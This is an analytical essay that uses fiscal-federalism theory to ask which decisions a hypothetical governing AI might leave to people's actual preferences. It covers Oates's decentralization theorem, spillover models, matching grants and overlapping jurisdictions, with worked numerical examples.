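# Fiscal federalism and subsidiarity as rules for dividing decisions in an AI-run order

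## The problem of deciding which level decides

Fiscal federalism is the branch of public economics that studies how a country should divide taxing, spending and regulating among its levels of government. Subsidiarity, a principle from moral and legal thought, favours the more local authority unless there is good reason to go higher. People turn to both when they argue over whether a town, a province or a national ministry should run the schools or pay for the sea wall. Both give roughly the same answer, that a decision belongs to the smallest unit that contains its effects.

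Suppose a very capable AI, the *central AI*, holds final power and governs by what people would want if they were better informed and more reflective. Some people will object that their present wishes should still rule on some matters, even where the AI thinks those wishes are mistaken. If the AI's designers accept this objection in principle, they then have to specify which matters it covers and what size of group it applies to.

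### What people want and what they would want

*Actual preferences* are what people want now. *Idealized values* are what they would want if they were better informed, more reflective or otherwise improved. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004), an early proposal for what a superintelligent AI should aim at, gives a simple example. Fred asks for box A because he believes it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. His actual preference is for A and his idealized preference is for B, and hardly anyone would think it helps him to be given the empty box.

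The full proposal applies this to everyone at once. A later wiki entry, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, describes an AI that does what existing humans would want if they knew everything it knew, thought as fast as it did and knew themselves perfectly. It does this to whatever extent most of them would then want the same things.

How troubling this is depends on how far the improved person is from the present one. Yudkowsky counts Fred's case as a short distance, because Fred would agree about the boxes as soon as someone explained. At medium distance, a person would need long education and argument before the conclusion seemed obvious. At long distance, the present person finds the improved wish incomprehensible. Yudkowsky thinks a human helper should go no further than what the friend would readily agree to. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper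 should accept that, because people extrapolate one another badly and meddle too readily. He does not apply this rule directly to AI, which in his view calls for different precautions. But the objection to a central AI is clearly strongest at the longer distances. An AI that swaps the boxes does Fred a favour, but the same definition also covers something quite different, such as an AI closing the village pub because the regulars would have lost interest in it after thirty years of study.

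This dispute resembles one in political theory. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) compares an AI that follows people's expressed wishes to a delegate, a representative who votes as her constituents tell her to. It compares an AI that acts on people's informed or idealized wishes to a trustee, a representative who votes for what she judges to be in her constituents' interest.

Writers on AI disagree about how much people's actual preferences should count. *Position* (2026), a workshop paper, opposes aligning AI to aggregated human preferences, arguing that even coherent and locally legitimate preferences often drive societies toward dysfunction. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) addresses the opposite worry, that an AI's alignment can subject people to norms they do not hold. One of its examples is an AI that refuses a request to gender the language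 of an email draft. Its argument is about whether alignment could coerce in principle, not whether it ever does. Today's user can take the email to another chatbot or write it herself. Under a central AI there may be nowhere else to take it, so the worry has more force there than in the paper's example.

Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, come closest to addressing the question of levels. They ask when an AI may resist someone's stated wishes for the sake of longer-term flourishing, and who has the standing to define flourishing. Their candidates include individuals, communities, AI companies and democratic institutions. They favour many centres of oversight over one, but leave open which centre should decide which matters.

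### Why "what affects only you" covers so little

The natural first answer is that people should decide matters that affect only them, an idea John Stuart Mill made famous in *On Liberty* (1859). For example, people would choose the colour of their own bedroom walls, and the AI could at most offer an opinion.

Yudkowsky considers an AI that would give every individual their own wish, which would avoid what he calls "a tyranny of the extrapolated majority". He rejects it as a starting point because somebody would first have to fix who counts as an individual and how individuals' wishes interact. Any mistake there would be permanent, because a collective process can later hand matters over to individuals, but a purely individual one can't return them to collective control. One difficult case is a six-month-old, whose own wishes, extrapolated without reference to anyone else's, might not lead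 toward becoming an ordinary human being. His objection is mostly to permanence, so it has less force against a protected area of choice that people could later redraw. He also thinks that humanity's extrapolated wishes should choose a small set of universal background rules and leave the details of individual lives alone, but many decisions fall between the two.

Almost everything falls between the purely private and the purely public. The economist Richard Musgrave remarks, in *Public Expenditures*, that apart from defence it is hard to find an item in a government's budget that does not partly serve private wants. Private purchases, in turn, often affect other people. One household's shade trees please the neighbours, and its smoke annoys them. Loud music, a dog or a garden bonfire affects more than one person but far fewer than everyone.

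Shrinking every group until it holds only people who agree would usually lose the savings that come from sharing, and some things cannot be copied on demand for each new group. Tiebout (1956), in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures*, built a model in which people move to whichever town offers the services they want. If there are infinitely many towns, and serving twice as many people always takes twice the services, each voter can find a town that fits exactly, and the solution may collapse into "making each person his own municipal government". Tiebout dismissed this version as not even a first approximation of reality. His example of something that cannot be copied is a beach. If a town's residents want 500 yards of beach for 13,000 people and the town has 600 yards, it cannot double its population without leaving them less beach than they want.

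So a rule for the intermediate cases has to deal with groups, and with the ways in which groups affect each other.

### Communities, shared goods and spillovers

A *community* is any self-governing unit below the centre, with or without a territory. A village is a community, and so is a self-governing religious order with houses in forty countries.

A *local public good* is something that everyone in an area shares and whose benefits mostly stay in that area, such as street lighting. *An Economic Theory of Fiscal Decentralization* (Tiebout, 1961) gives other examples. A truck that sprays against mosquitoes protects a whole town about equally. An air raid siren at the corner of Hollywood and Vine in Los Angeles does more for someone one block away than for someone forty blocks away, and nothing for a resident of Bangor, Maine. A soldier who protects California protects Maine just as much,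 so national defence is a public good but not a local one.

A *spillover* is an effect of a community's decision on people outside it who had no say in the decision. If one town sprays for mosquitoes and the next does not, the second town still gets fewer bites. If both spray, the first town also benefits from the second town's spraying. Spillovers can also do harm, as when a town lets a factory pollute a river that people downstream drink from.

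The usual result is that communities underprovide goods whose benefits spill over, because the people deciding don't count the benefits to outsiders. *Fiscal Federalism in the Twenty-First Century* (Agrawal, Brueckner and Brülhart, 2024) uses the case of residents who visit the parks of the next town. In an invented example, a park costs 100 and is worth 80 to the town's own residents and 40 to visiting neighbours. The park is worth building because its total benefit is 120, but the town's voters count only their own 80 and turn it down.

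To *internalize* an effect is to give the decision to a unit large enough to include everyone the decision helps or harms. Here, a parks district covering both towns would do, since its voters would weigh the whole 120. In another remedy, which Agrawal and colleagues trace to the economist Wallace Oates, the central government pays a share of the cost that grows with the spillover. If it pays a third, the town pays about 67 for a park worth 80 to it, and so builds. This remedy leaves the decision with the town, which matters to anyone who wants to keep choices local.

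A unit's proper size depends on costs and preferences as well as spillovers. Tiebout imagines a city in which everyone wants the same amount of police protection and a patrol car protects every house in its precinct equally. Cost per resident is high in a very small precinct because few people share it, and high in a very large one because transport costs rise. In his figures, 600 units of protection cost each resident $60 in a precinct of one square mile, $42 in one of five and $127 in one of nine. The cheapest size also depends on how much protection people want. It is three square miles at 200 units per resident and seven at 900. Tiebout does not draw the conclusion, but it follows that boundaries can't be settled before preferences are known. Boundaries that suit what people want now may also not suit what they would want on reflection.

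An *actual-preference domain* is a set of decisions in which people's actual preferences settle the outcome, even if an AI thinks their idealized values differ. Suppose a village votes to switch off its street lamps at midnight, and the central AI has good evidence that the villagers would have voted the other way if they had spent one winter without the lamps. If village lighting falls inside the domain, the AI may tell them so, but the lamps still go off at midnight.

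Human governments sometimes overrule what consumers choose, in cases that Musgrave calls *merit wants*. They forbid minors to buy guns, restrict drugs for adults, and subsidize schooling because they think families would spend too little on it. Musgrave treats these cases as exceptions to a theory that otherwise takes individual preferences as they stand, and he concedes that they do not fit the theory readily. Under a central AI, idealized values are the default, and someone has to mark out and defend the exceptions where actual preferences govern.

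### What the existing theory was for

Musgrave also gave economists their standard list of what governments do. *Allocation* means providing goods that markets undersupply because people can enjoy them without paying, such as defence or clean air. *Distribution* means taxing some people and paying others to bring incomes closer to what society thinks is right. *Stabilization* means steadying employment and prices.

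Oates (2002), in *Assignment of Responsibilities and Fiscal Federalism*, gives the usual reasons for leaving economic stabilisation and redistribution mainly to the centre. If a town cuts taxes to revive its economy, residents will spend most of the money on things made elsewhere. If it taxes its rich heavily to help its poor, it may lose the rich and attract more poor. Oates cites some evidence for this second effect, an econometric study by Jonah Gelbach which found that welfare levels in American states influenced where recipients moved, and that states paid less as a result. The case for local decisions is strong for the provision of public services, and economists built the theory of assignment mainly around it. The theory is therefore likely to help an AI-run order assign decisions about services such as street lamps and rivers, but not to help much with deciding who should own what.

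According to fiscal federalism, the economic tradition, local choice does better than a uniform national level of service where tastes differ and benefits stay local. Oates's decentralization theorem states the conditions. Fiscal federalism therefore favours providing each service at the "lowest level of government that encompasses spatially the benefits and costs". Under subsidiarity, the moral and legal tradition, the more local unit should decide unless whoever wants to move the decision up can give a good reason. The best-known statements of subsidiarity are in Catholic social teaching and the treaties of the European Union.

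The economists did not think efficiency alone settled the matter. States may federate for a common defence or to guarantee every citizen some minimum of public services. Musgrave (1961), in *Approaches to a Fiscal Theory of Political Federalism*, calls the final choice among such aims "a matter of political philosophy rather than economics". Oates says he offers guidelines rather than absolute rules.

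Nobody devised either tradition with AI in mind. Oates was writing about finance ministries and town councils. He argued for local provision partly because a central agency has a hard time finding out what people in each place want.

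## The decentralization theorem, with a worked example

Wallace Oates published the decentralization theorem in his 1972 book *Fiscal Federalism*. It compares two ways of providing a local public good such as street lighting. Each community can have the level that is efficient for its own residents, or all communities can have the same level. The theorem assumes that the centre can't provide the good more cheaply than the communities can, and that what one community provides doesn't affect anyone outside it. Under these assumptions, welfare with locally efficient levels will "always be at least as high (and typically higher)", as Oates writes in a passage quoted by Ponce-Rodríguez, Hankla and colleagues in *Rethinking the Political Economy of Decentralization*.

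"Efficient" here means *Pareto-efficient*: no change could make one person better off without making someone else worse off. For lamps that a whole town shares, this roughly means adding them until the next one would cost more than it is worth to all the residents together.

### Why the theorem holds

To prove the theorem, let N₁(g) be town 1's gain from g lamps after paying for them, and let N₂(g) be town 2's. Town 1's efficient level maximizes N₁, so no uniform level can give town 1 more, and the same is true of town 2. The two towns' total gain under a uniform level therefore can't exceed their total when each has its own efficient level. The totals are equal only if a single level is best for both towns, which is why Oates could promise only "at least as high".

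The result therefore depends almost entirely on the conditions. If town 1's lamps also light the road into town 2, then N₂ depends on town 1's choice, and the level that is best for town 1 may be too low for the two towns together. If the centre can buy lamps in bulk, each town gains more from the same number of lamps under central provision, and the theorem's comparison again no longer holds. The theorem also assumes that each town provides its efficient level, so it doesn't support leaving the choice to a council that lights only the mayor's street. Ponce-Rodríguez and colleagues report the complaint that Oates assumed a benevolent government, one that maximizes its people's welfare.

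The last condition is the *uniformity assumption*, that a central authority must provide the same level everywhere. Without it, the centre could copy whatever the towns would have chosen and do just as well. Oates made uniformity true almost by definition. Breton, in *An Introduction to Decentralization Failure*, finds this unconvincing.

The theorem's conditions are easy to forget. *On the Optimal Allocation of Responsibilities* (2025) leaves them out, saying that local provision will "always be more efficient", and takes this to suggest that most powers belong at the local level. That doesn't follow unless the conditions hold for most powers.

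Efficient levels can also differ for reasons other than taste, and Resources' *Thinking about Environmental Federalism* mentions production costs and other local peculiarities. The efficient depth for drains may be shallower in a town built on rock than in one built on sand, even if their residents feel the same about flooding. The example below varies only tastes, but differences in cost would also make a uniform level worse.

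### Adding spillovers

The absence of spillovers is probably the hardest condition to meet. A small model shows what happens when it fails.

Two communities each decide how much of a good to provide, g₁ and g₂. Community 1 values each unit of its own provision at a₁ and each unit of community 2's at s·a₁. Community 2 likewise values its own units at a₂ and its neighbour's at s·a₂. Here s is the strength of the spillover. At s = 0 neither community benefits from the other's provision, and at s = 1 each values a unit next door as much as a unit at home. Providing g units costs g²/2, so the marginal cost (the cost per unit of a small increase) is g.

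*Local choice.* Each community ignores what its neighbour gains and can't control what its neighbour does. Community 1 therefore chooses g₁ to maximize a₁g₁ − g₁²/2. It stops when the next unit would cost as much as its residents gain from it, which gives g₁ = a₁. Likewise, g₂ = a₂.

*The best outcome.* One more unit from community 1 is worth a₁ at home and s·a₂ next door. Someone who counted both would choose

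g₁ = a₁ + s·a₂ and g₂ = a₂ + s·a₁.

*The best uniform level.* One more unit in both places is worth (1 + s)(a₁ + a₂) in total and costs 2g. The best single level is therefore

g = (1 + s)(a₁ + a₂)/2,

which is the average of the two best levels.

With this cost function, a community that misses its best level by d causes a total loss of d²/2 to the two communities. Under local choice, community 1 falls short by s·a₂ and community 2 by s·a₁, so the total loss is s²(a₁² + a₂²)/2. Under a uniform level, one community gets too much and the other too little, each by (1 − s)|a₁ − a₂|/2, so the total loss is (1 − s)²(a₁ − a₂)²/4.

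Now let a₁ = 6 and a₂ = 2, so that community 1 cares three times as much about the good.

| Spillover s | Local choice | Best levels | Best uniform level | Loss under local choice | Loss under uniformity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 and 2 | 6 and 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 6 and 2 | 6.4 and 3.2 | 4.8 | 0.8 | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 6 and 2 | 7 and 5 | 6 | 5 | 1 |

With no spillover (s = 0), Oates's theorem applies and local choice loses nothing. With these tastes, the loss is 20s² under local choice and 4(1 − s)² under the uniform level. The two losses are equal at about s = 0.31, and local choice does better than the uniform level only when s is below that value.

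Stronger spillovers strengthen the case for central choice. They make local choice worse, because each community ignores a larger benefit to its neighbour. They also make uniformity less harmful, because the best levels for the two communities move closer together. At s = 1 both communities should provide 8 units, so a uniform rule causes no loss.

The model also shows how much cheaper central provision would have to be to overturn the theorem's conclusion. With no spillover, local choice produces a net benefit of 20 and the best uniform level produces 16. The centre matches local choice only if it can provide the good for four-fifths of what the communities would pay.

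### What the rule weighs

If the two communities have the same tastes, a uniform level suits both exactly, so its loss is zero at every value of s. Local choice loses s²a², where a is the shared taste. Central choice is therefore better whenever there is any spillover.

As tastes move apart, the spillover has to be stronger before the centre wins. Keep a₁ + a₂ at 8 and spread the two values:

| Tastes a₁ and a₂ | Spillover above which the centre does better |
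|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 0 |
| 5 and 3 | 0.20 |
| 6 and 2 | 0.31 |
| 7 and 1 | 0.38 |
| 8 and 0 | 0.41 |

The exact figures depend on the formulas for cost and benefit, but the pattern also appears elsewhere. Agrawal and colleagues describe a model by Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate in which two communities have different average tastes. In that model too, local choice is better when spillovers are weak, and central provision is better when they are strong. Janeba and Wilson (2010), in *Optimal Fiscal Federalism in the Presence of Tax Competition*, describe Oates's approach as balancing the inefficiencies of central provision against those of local provision.

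So the usual slogan, that a decision belongs to the smallest unit that contains its effects, can give the wrong answer. At s = 0.2 the effects reach both communities, so under the slogan a unit covering both would decide. If that unit then sets one level for everyone, the loss rises from 0.8 to 2.56. Designers who gave a central AI every decision with outside effects, and had it apply one rule to all communities, would make this mistake repeatedly, because nearly every decision has some outside effect. They would need to know how much communities disagree as well as how much spills over, because a local veto protects very little where everyone wants much the same thing.

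Harmful spillovers can strengthen the case for local choice. Suppose two villages pump from the same aquifer and s = −0.2, so each unit one village pumps harms the other by 0.2 times what a unit of its own water is worth to it. Local choice again loses 0.8, now because the villages pump too much. But the best levels have moved apart, to 5.6 and 0.8, and the best uniform quota now loses 5.76. The harm has to reach s = −0.81 before a uniform quota does better than local choice. This result depends on the village that wants water most also suffering most from its neighbour's pumping. If each unit did the same fixed harm to either village, the loss from uniformity would stay at 4. In both cases, a uniform quota is a poor way to limit harm between places that want very different amounts.

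All of these comparisons add up gains and losses across communities, so a higher total can hide a loss to one of them. At s = 0.5, moving from local choice to the uniform level raises the two communities' combined net benefit from 32 to 36. Community 1's share rises from 24 to 36, while community 2's falls from 8 to zero, because it has to provide 6 units of something its residents barely want, at a cost that cancels out everything they gain. Community 1 could compensate its neighbour and still come out ahead, but the theorem doesn't require it to, so community 2 would have good reason to oppose the move even if it accepted all the figures.

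### When a little more spillover helps local choice

In the example, every increase in s strengthens the case for centralization. Koethenbuerger (2007), in *Revisiting the "Decentralization Theorem"*, shows that this need not happen. He keeps Oates's well-meaning governments and a centre that must provide one level for all, but instead assumes that each unit costs the same and that further units are worth less as people get more of them. Residents of each region enjoy their own provision plus a fraction of their neighbour's.

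His abstract says that more spillovers may reduce "the difference in utility of centralization and decentralization". He measures this difference as welfare under the centre minus welfare under local choice, which is already negative in the cases at issue. Reducing it therefore increases local choice's lead rather than making the two systems more alike.

When the spillover gets slightly stronger, people benefit a little more from everything their neighbours already provide, so the system that provides more in total gains more. Counting spillovers gives a centre reason to provide more, but it also caters to the average taste, so the two regions acting separately can outspend it if the keen region would spend heavily on its own.

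His formulas can be applied to two regions with tastes of 7 and 2, the pair in his own illustration, assuming that the value of a further unit falls with the square root of the amount consumed. With no spillover, each region provides the square of its taste, so the regions provide 49 and 4 units, or 53 in total. The centre aims at the average taste of 4.5 and provides 20.25 units in each region, or 40.5 in total. Combined welfare is 12.5 higher under local choice. If 5 percent of each region's provision benefits the other, the regions cut back to about 50.5 units in total, because each relies a little on its neighbour. Their combined welfare still rises by about 2.5, compared with only about 2.0 under the centre, so local choice's lead grows to 13.

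Stronger spillovers add to local choice's lead only when spillovers are small and the value of further units falls slowly enough. If that value falls quickly, the keen region has no reason to spend so much more than the centre would, and stronger spillovers never add to the lead. Koethenbuerger thinks earlier work missed the effect because economists used convenient formulas that hide it, such as Besley and Coate's logarithmic one.

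He also proves that the effect can occur only where local choice is already better. As spillovers grow, the ranking changes at most once, from local to central. Oates's broad rule therefore holds here, though Koethenbuerger warns that it might not in models where local choice has other defects or the centre has other advantages. In practice, a small increase in spillovers is not always a reason to move a decision to the centre. It depends partly on how much each system would provide.

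### Paying communities for what they give outsiders

Instead of moving a decision up, the centre can use the other standard remedy, a grant (Tresch, 2008), like the one that leads a town to build its park once the centre pays a third of the cost. Economists call a payment for benefits to outsiders a *Pigouvian subsidy*. Bird and Smart (2009), in *Earmarked Grants and Accountability in Government*, say that in the standard textbook view, matching grants, which pay a share of local spending, are reserved for cases with significant spillovers of this kind.

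In the two-community model at s = 0.5, each unit that community 1 provides is worth 1 to its neighbour, and each unit that community 2 provides is worth 3. At the best levels, the neighbour receives one-seventh of the benefit of community 1's last unit and three-fifths of the benefit of community 2's. If the centre pays those shares of each community's costs, the communities, each acting in its own interest, expand to the best levels: community 1 from 6 units to 7, and community 2 from 2 to 5.

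If each community pays for the grant its neighbour receives, since it is the one that benefits, the results compare as follows.

| At s = 0.5 | Levels | Net benefit to 1 | Net benefit to 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local choice | 6 and 2 | 24 | 8 | 32 |
| Best uniform level | 6 and 6 | 36 | 0 | 36 |
| Grants paid for by the neighbour | 7 and 5 | 28.5 | 8.5 | 37 |

Both communities do better than under local choice, and community 2 no longer has a reason to object. If both had the same grant rate, at least one would provide too much or too little of the good, because the right rate for each depends on how much its neighbour wants the good.

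The right matching rate depends on whether it is a share of the total cost or an addition to each dollar the state spends. The Center for the Study of Federalism's *Fiscal Federalism*, an encyclopedia entry, gives the example of a state whose environmental spending sends 25 percent of its additional benefits to other states, and suggests a federal match of 25 percent. This works if the federal government pays a quarter of the total cost. If it instead adds 25 cents to every dollar the state spends, the state still pays 80 percent of the cost for 75 percent of the benefit, and spends too little. To correct this, the federal government would have to add a third of a dollar, or 0.25 divided by 0.75, to each state dollar.

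In *A New Approach to Evaluating the Welfare Effects of Decentralized Policies*, Agrawal and colleagues give the same formula in general terms. Their version uses the *marginal corrective transfer*, the share of funding a federal government should provide so that a locality takes outside effects into account. These effects include spillovers in the sense used here and changes in other places' tax revenue when people or firms move. When researchers compared six areas of American policy, the largest transfer was for school education, and the most negative was for the subsidies and tax credits that states use to lure firms from one another. A negative transfer means the federal government should in effect charge states for those policies. A charge would also suit the two villages that share an aquifer, because each could still choose how much to pump.

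Grants would let a central AI give a community reason to consider what outsiders gain, without overruling its vote. Suppose the lamps that a village wants to switch off at midnight also help drivers from the next valley. The AI could offer to pay part of the electricity bill to keep them on, and the villagers could still say no. The offer should match what the drivers gain. If the AI added a bonus because it thought the villagers would be happier with the lamps on, it would be using the grant to correct their preferences, which needs a different defence.

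Grants also reduce what the centre needs to know. To set a payment per unit, it has to know what one more unit is worth to outsiders, but not how much the residents want the good or what it costs them to provide. The outsiders' benefit can still be hard to estimate, and Agrawal and colleagues stress that the right rate depends on detailed and reliable estimates of how people and governments respond. They add that a government with those estimates might use them for its own political ends.

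Communities respond to matching grants. When Canada capped the grants to some provinces, those provinces cut the affected spending relative to the others. But recipients can also relabel ordinary spending as the kind that earns a grant. *Externalities and Bailouts* describes how a community may deliberately provide too little of a service so that the central government will provide it at no local cost. In the paper's simulations this works better for large communities than for small ones, so a central authority that wants its grants to work has to be willing to let a big city go without the service. Agrawal and colleagues know of no empirical study that measures whether matching grants leave people better off overall.

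Oates would use matching grants only for programmes with spillovers. He thinks other transfers should be fixed sums, so that a community pays the full cost of anything extra it decides to do. If the centre pays part of the cost of something that benefits only residents, they will vote for more of it than is worth the full cost.

Local governments can also correct spillovers without central money. Ponce-Rodríguez and colleagues extend Oates's theorem to a system in which voters elect local governments but national party leaders choose the candidates. The leaders want votes everywhere, so local politicians who hope for another nomination have a reason to consider neighboring towns. Agrawal and colleagues describe what they regard as an unusual exception to the general view that spillovers cause inefficiency. In a model by Dietmar Wellisch, communities voluntarily pay one another to prevent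 unwanted migration, and those payments also correct spillovers.

No grant works if almost all of the benefit goes to outsiders. As a community's share of the benefit shrinks toward zero, the amount the centre must add to each local dollar grows without limit. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that the centre would then have to provide the service itself.

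## Why the areas that decisions affect do not nest

A grant leaves a decision with the town and changes what the town pays. A more ambitious remedy is to draw each unit's borders so that no effects spill over them. Breton (1965) called this a *perfect mapping* in *A Theory of Government Grants*, Olson (1969) called it *fiscal equivalence* in *The Principle of "Fiscal Equivalence"*, and Oates called it *perfect correspondence* in his 1972 book. The three ideas are nearly the same. As *Fiscal federalism and political decision structures* puts it, the area where a policy's benefits fall should coincide with the borders of the government that runs and finances it.

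A unit can fail this condition by being too big, like a province-wide board that sets the hours of one village's street lamps, or too small, like a town that pollutes drinking water outside its borders. If all units met the condition, designers of an AI-run order could let actual preferences decide in every unit, because no decision would affect outsiders.

Ideally, each service would have its own set of jurisdictions. Tiebout's 1961 essay allows for this, with a separate agency for each public good and separate branch governments under each agency. Musgrave (1971), in *Economics of Fiscal Federalism*, observes that services differ in their spatial patterns, so the principle would call for different, overlapping jurisdictions. Most countries, however, are built mainly from *nested units*, meaning that any two units are either separate or one lies wholly inside the other, like villages in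 a district and districts in a province.

### Three towns and three maps

Take three neighbouring towns, A, B and C. A river links A and B, and whatever either town puts into it affects the other. B and C share an airshed, an area where the same air circulates. A and C share a language that few people in B speak, and run one school system in it.

Perfect correspondence requires a river unit AB, an air unit BC and a school unit AC. Units AB and BC both include B, but neither lies inside the other, so a nested order can't contain both. The same is true of any two of the three units, so the designers can keep only one. If they keep AB, they have to assign decisions about air and schools either to a unit of all three towns or to the towns separately.

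Both errors cause losses. In an invented example, B could fit either of two smoke filters to its brickworks, each costing 10. The member towns split the cost equally, and a majority of them must approve the filter.

| Filter costing 10 | B decides alone | B and C decide | A, B and C decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worth 7 to B and 6 to C | No | Yes | Yes |
| Worth 4 to B and 4 to C | No | No | Yes |

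Only the first filter is worth having, and only the unit that matches the airshed decides correctly on both. B, deciding alone, turns down the first filter, just as the town turned down its park. The three-town unit approves the second because A, which gets nothing from it, pays a third of the bill and is outvoted two to one.

Suppose the three-town unit decides all three functions, and each function has one project like the bad filter, worth 4 to each of the two towns it serves. Every project passes by two votes to one. Each town is on the winning side twice but pays 10 in total for benefits worth 8, so all three end up worse off.

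The mismatch can grow with the number of communities. A nested order over *n* communities can have at most 2*n* − 1 different units, made up of the communities themselves and at most *n* − 1 larger ones, because each merger reduces the number of separate pieces by at least one. If twenty villages lie along a single road and each decision affects some unbroken run of neighbours, there are 210 possible runs, and a nested order can match at most 39 of them. This overstates the practical problem, since real spillovers won't use all 210 and a border that is off by one village may do little harm. But the villages are also an easy case because their effects follow the road, while some affected groups, such as a religious order with houses in forty countries, are too spread out to fit inside any province.

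Sometimes even one good has no single best area. Casella and Frey (1992), in *Federalism and clubs*, give the example of money. A currency becomes more useful as a means of payment as more people use it, so the best area for that purpose is as large as possible. As a tool for steadying the economy or financing a budget, it works best among people who want roughly the same policy, and they may occupy a much smaller area.

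### A few general units or many special ones

The political scientists Liesbet Hooghe and Gary Marks distinguish two ways of dividing up authority. In their Type I, a small number of general-purpose governments each handle many tasks, and nobody belongs to two governments at the same level. In Type II, many units each handle one task, and their memberships can overlap. Type I is simpler, but it produces the errors in the filter example. Setting up AB, BC and AC side by side, as in Type II, is meant to avoid those errors.

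Type II has long had defenders. In 1961 Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren described American metropolitan areas as *polycentric*, meaning that they have many centres of decision that are formally independent of one another. They argued that this arrangement need not be chaotic, although reformers thought it was. Casella and Frey call their version *functional federalism*, and Frey and Reiner Eichenberger later developed it into a proposal for "functional, overlapping, competing jurisdictions" with powers to tax their members.

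Overlap has a political justification as well as an economic one. Casella and Frey take it from Ostrom's reading of *The Federalist*, the essays that defended the draft American constitution. If different communities of interest organize independent governments, one group is very unlikely to dominate all of them. That protection would weaken if a single AI administered every unit, even with separate electorates.

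Governments already use special-purpose units widely. Casella and Frey report that the number of special districts in the United States, excluding school districts, rose from 18,323 in 1962 to 29,532 in 1987, almost twice the number of towns. One of them, the Port Authority, serves parts of both New York and New Jersey. The Swiss canton of Thurgau had 442 functional units in 1987 for about 250,000 people, or about one for every 570. They supplied water and gas, collected rubbish, ran fire brigades and kept homes for the aged. So overlap on this scale is workable, at least in a rich and orderly canton that also has ordinary governments. Casella and Frey concede that their examples may be special and that a whole political system perhaps couldn't run on single-purpose units alone.

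The usual reply is that so many units cost too much to run. Baleiras (2001), in *To Fragment or to Consolidate Jurisdictions*, orders eight hypothetical public goods by the size of the unit that would best provide each. Several of these sizes are close together, and one government can provide several goods with the same staff and offices, so he suggests that a pragmatic designer would settle for about three layers: many small governments for the first three goods, fewer and larger ones for the next two, and a national government for the rest. Many countries have roughly this structure.

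His argument is about size, but areas of similar size can still have borders that cross. In the three-town example, the best size for all three functions is two towns, yet their borders cross. Casella and Frey make the general point that merging units to save money reduces the number of borders, but the remaining ones may still cross. Baleiras does cite work by Hochman, Pines and Thisse which implies that one metropolitan government should provide all local goods whose service areas overlap. Under that rule, A, B and C would share one council and accept the occasional bad filter.

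Apart from the cost of offices, overlap can also raise taxes. Ruggieri (2024), in *A Spatial Theory of Overlapping Local Governments*, describes a typical American location as served by several specialized governments that all tax the same property. Berry (2008), in *Piling On*, argues that such governments "overfish" their shared tax base. A library board that raises its rate gets all of the extra revenue, while the damage to the tax base falls partly on the school board and the park district. Using data from American counties, Berry finds that places with more overlapping jurisdictions have larger local public sectors. His abstract, reprinted in Good Authority's *The trouble with Tiebout*, puts the effect at roughly 10 percent of local revenue. Some of that money may buy services that residents want, so the figure isn't a direct measure of waste, but it is evidence against the hope that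 more units automatically mean tighter budgets.

### Scale against agreement

Even a perfectly drawn spillover area may be the wrong size for a government. *Local Decentralization and Optimal Government* describes a conflict between political consensus, which calls for very small units, and the savings of scale, which such units lose. Each newcomer adds a smaller saving than the last. If a service costs $100, the second person to join halves the first person's bill, while the hundred-and-first saves each of the others about a cent. Each newcomer may also want something different, so the group's choice moves further from what its members would have picked. For Baleiras, the best size is the one at which the total saving exceeds the total dissatisfaction by the most.

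People voting on whether to split a unit may not find that size. *Intermediate Public Economics* (Hindriks and Myles, 2004) uses a simple location model to show why. Suppose people are spread evenly along a 100-kilometre road with one clinic in the middle, and each kilometre from the clinic costs a person 1. The average cost is 25. If the road splits into two districts, each with a clinic at its centre, the average falls to 12.5. Splitting is therefore worthwhile if the second clinic costs less than 12.5 per person to run.

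But the gains are uneven. Everyone in the outer quarters, half the population, saves 25 kilometres, while people in the middle, who used to live next to the clinic, now travel up to 25. A majority will therefore vote to split at any cost below 25 per person. At a cost of 20, 55 percent are in favour, even though the average person loses 7.5. Distance can also represent disagreement instead of travel. Alberto Alesina and Enrico Spolaore similarly concluded that democratic choice tends to produce too many countries.

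This matters for a central AI that might let communities choose their own borders, because following their actual preferences can leave people worse off by their own present standards, not just by idealized ones. A vote to split leaves people worse off only when the cost of duplication is between 12.5 and 25, so the problem shrinks if duplication becomes cheap.

Communities can also get the savings of scale without merging. Baleiras notes that independent governments can buy jointly and keep their separate powers to decide. Breton describes how Canada's smaller provinces hire the federal police under individually negotiated contracts, and how the four Atlantic provinces have set up common structures for matters such as education policy. Because communities can get these savings by sharing a supplier, the savings are only sometimes a reason to share a government.

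### A regional level in between

Most of the theory compares one central government with many local ones. In *On the optimal allocation of responsibilities among national and subnational governments*, Shani and Reingewertz add a regional level, which many real systems have. They cite an OECD survey in which 72 percent of 135 countries had at least two levels below the national government.

In this model, each resident wants a certain number of units of a service. Each unit up to that number is worth *V* to the resident, and further units are worth nothing. The resident pays *C* for every unit the government supplies, and each government supplies the average number its residents want. If costs are the same at every level and people have sorted themselves even slightly by taste, the local level does best, as in Oates's theorem.

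In this model, a spillover occurs when a resident uses the next town's service because it is better than the one at home. Suppose a unit is worth 2 and costs 1, and the two towns supply 6 and 8 units. A visitor gains two extra units, worth 4, and costs the host town 8. If a region takes over, it considers both the visitor's gain and the host's cost, but it gives both towns the average, 7 units. As in the two-community model, the region does better than the towns if tastes are similar and spillovers are large. Shani and Reingewertz add that if the towns want very different amounts, they should keep the service no matter how many people cross the border. With these values, this is always true once one town supplies more than twice as much as the other. At 3 and 8 units, for example, a visitor gains 10 and still costs the host only 8, so each visit produces a net gain of 2.

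The regional level improves on a choice between town and nation because it lets A and B settle their river without involving everyone else, and it leaves the centre with less to do. But the model assumes that each locality belongs to exactly one region. If A and B form a region, the smoke that drifts from B to C crosses a regional border, and the three-town problem recurs between regions. Shani and Reingewertz also mention that a higher government could compensate the host town with a grant. Such payments don't depend on nesting. B could pay A for cleaner water and C could pay B for cleaner air, without anyone having to create a government for either pair.

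### What a capable AI would make cheaper

Breton lists four organizational costs that affect which level should hold a power: making preferences known, moving between jurisdictions, coordinating governments, and administering them. A capable AI would probably cut administration the most. According to Casella and Frey, economists dismissed the idea of a separate unit for each public good largely because organizing and managing so many seemed daunting. Much of what Baleiras calls operational cost, such as salaries and office space, is fixed for each unit. An AI that could keep the books of 442 units as easily as those of four would remove a large part of the objection to having so many.

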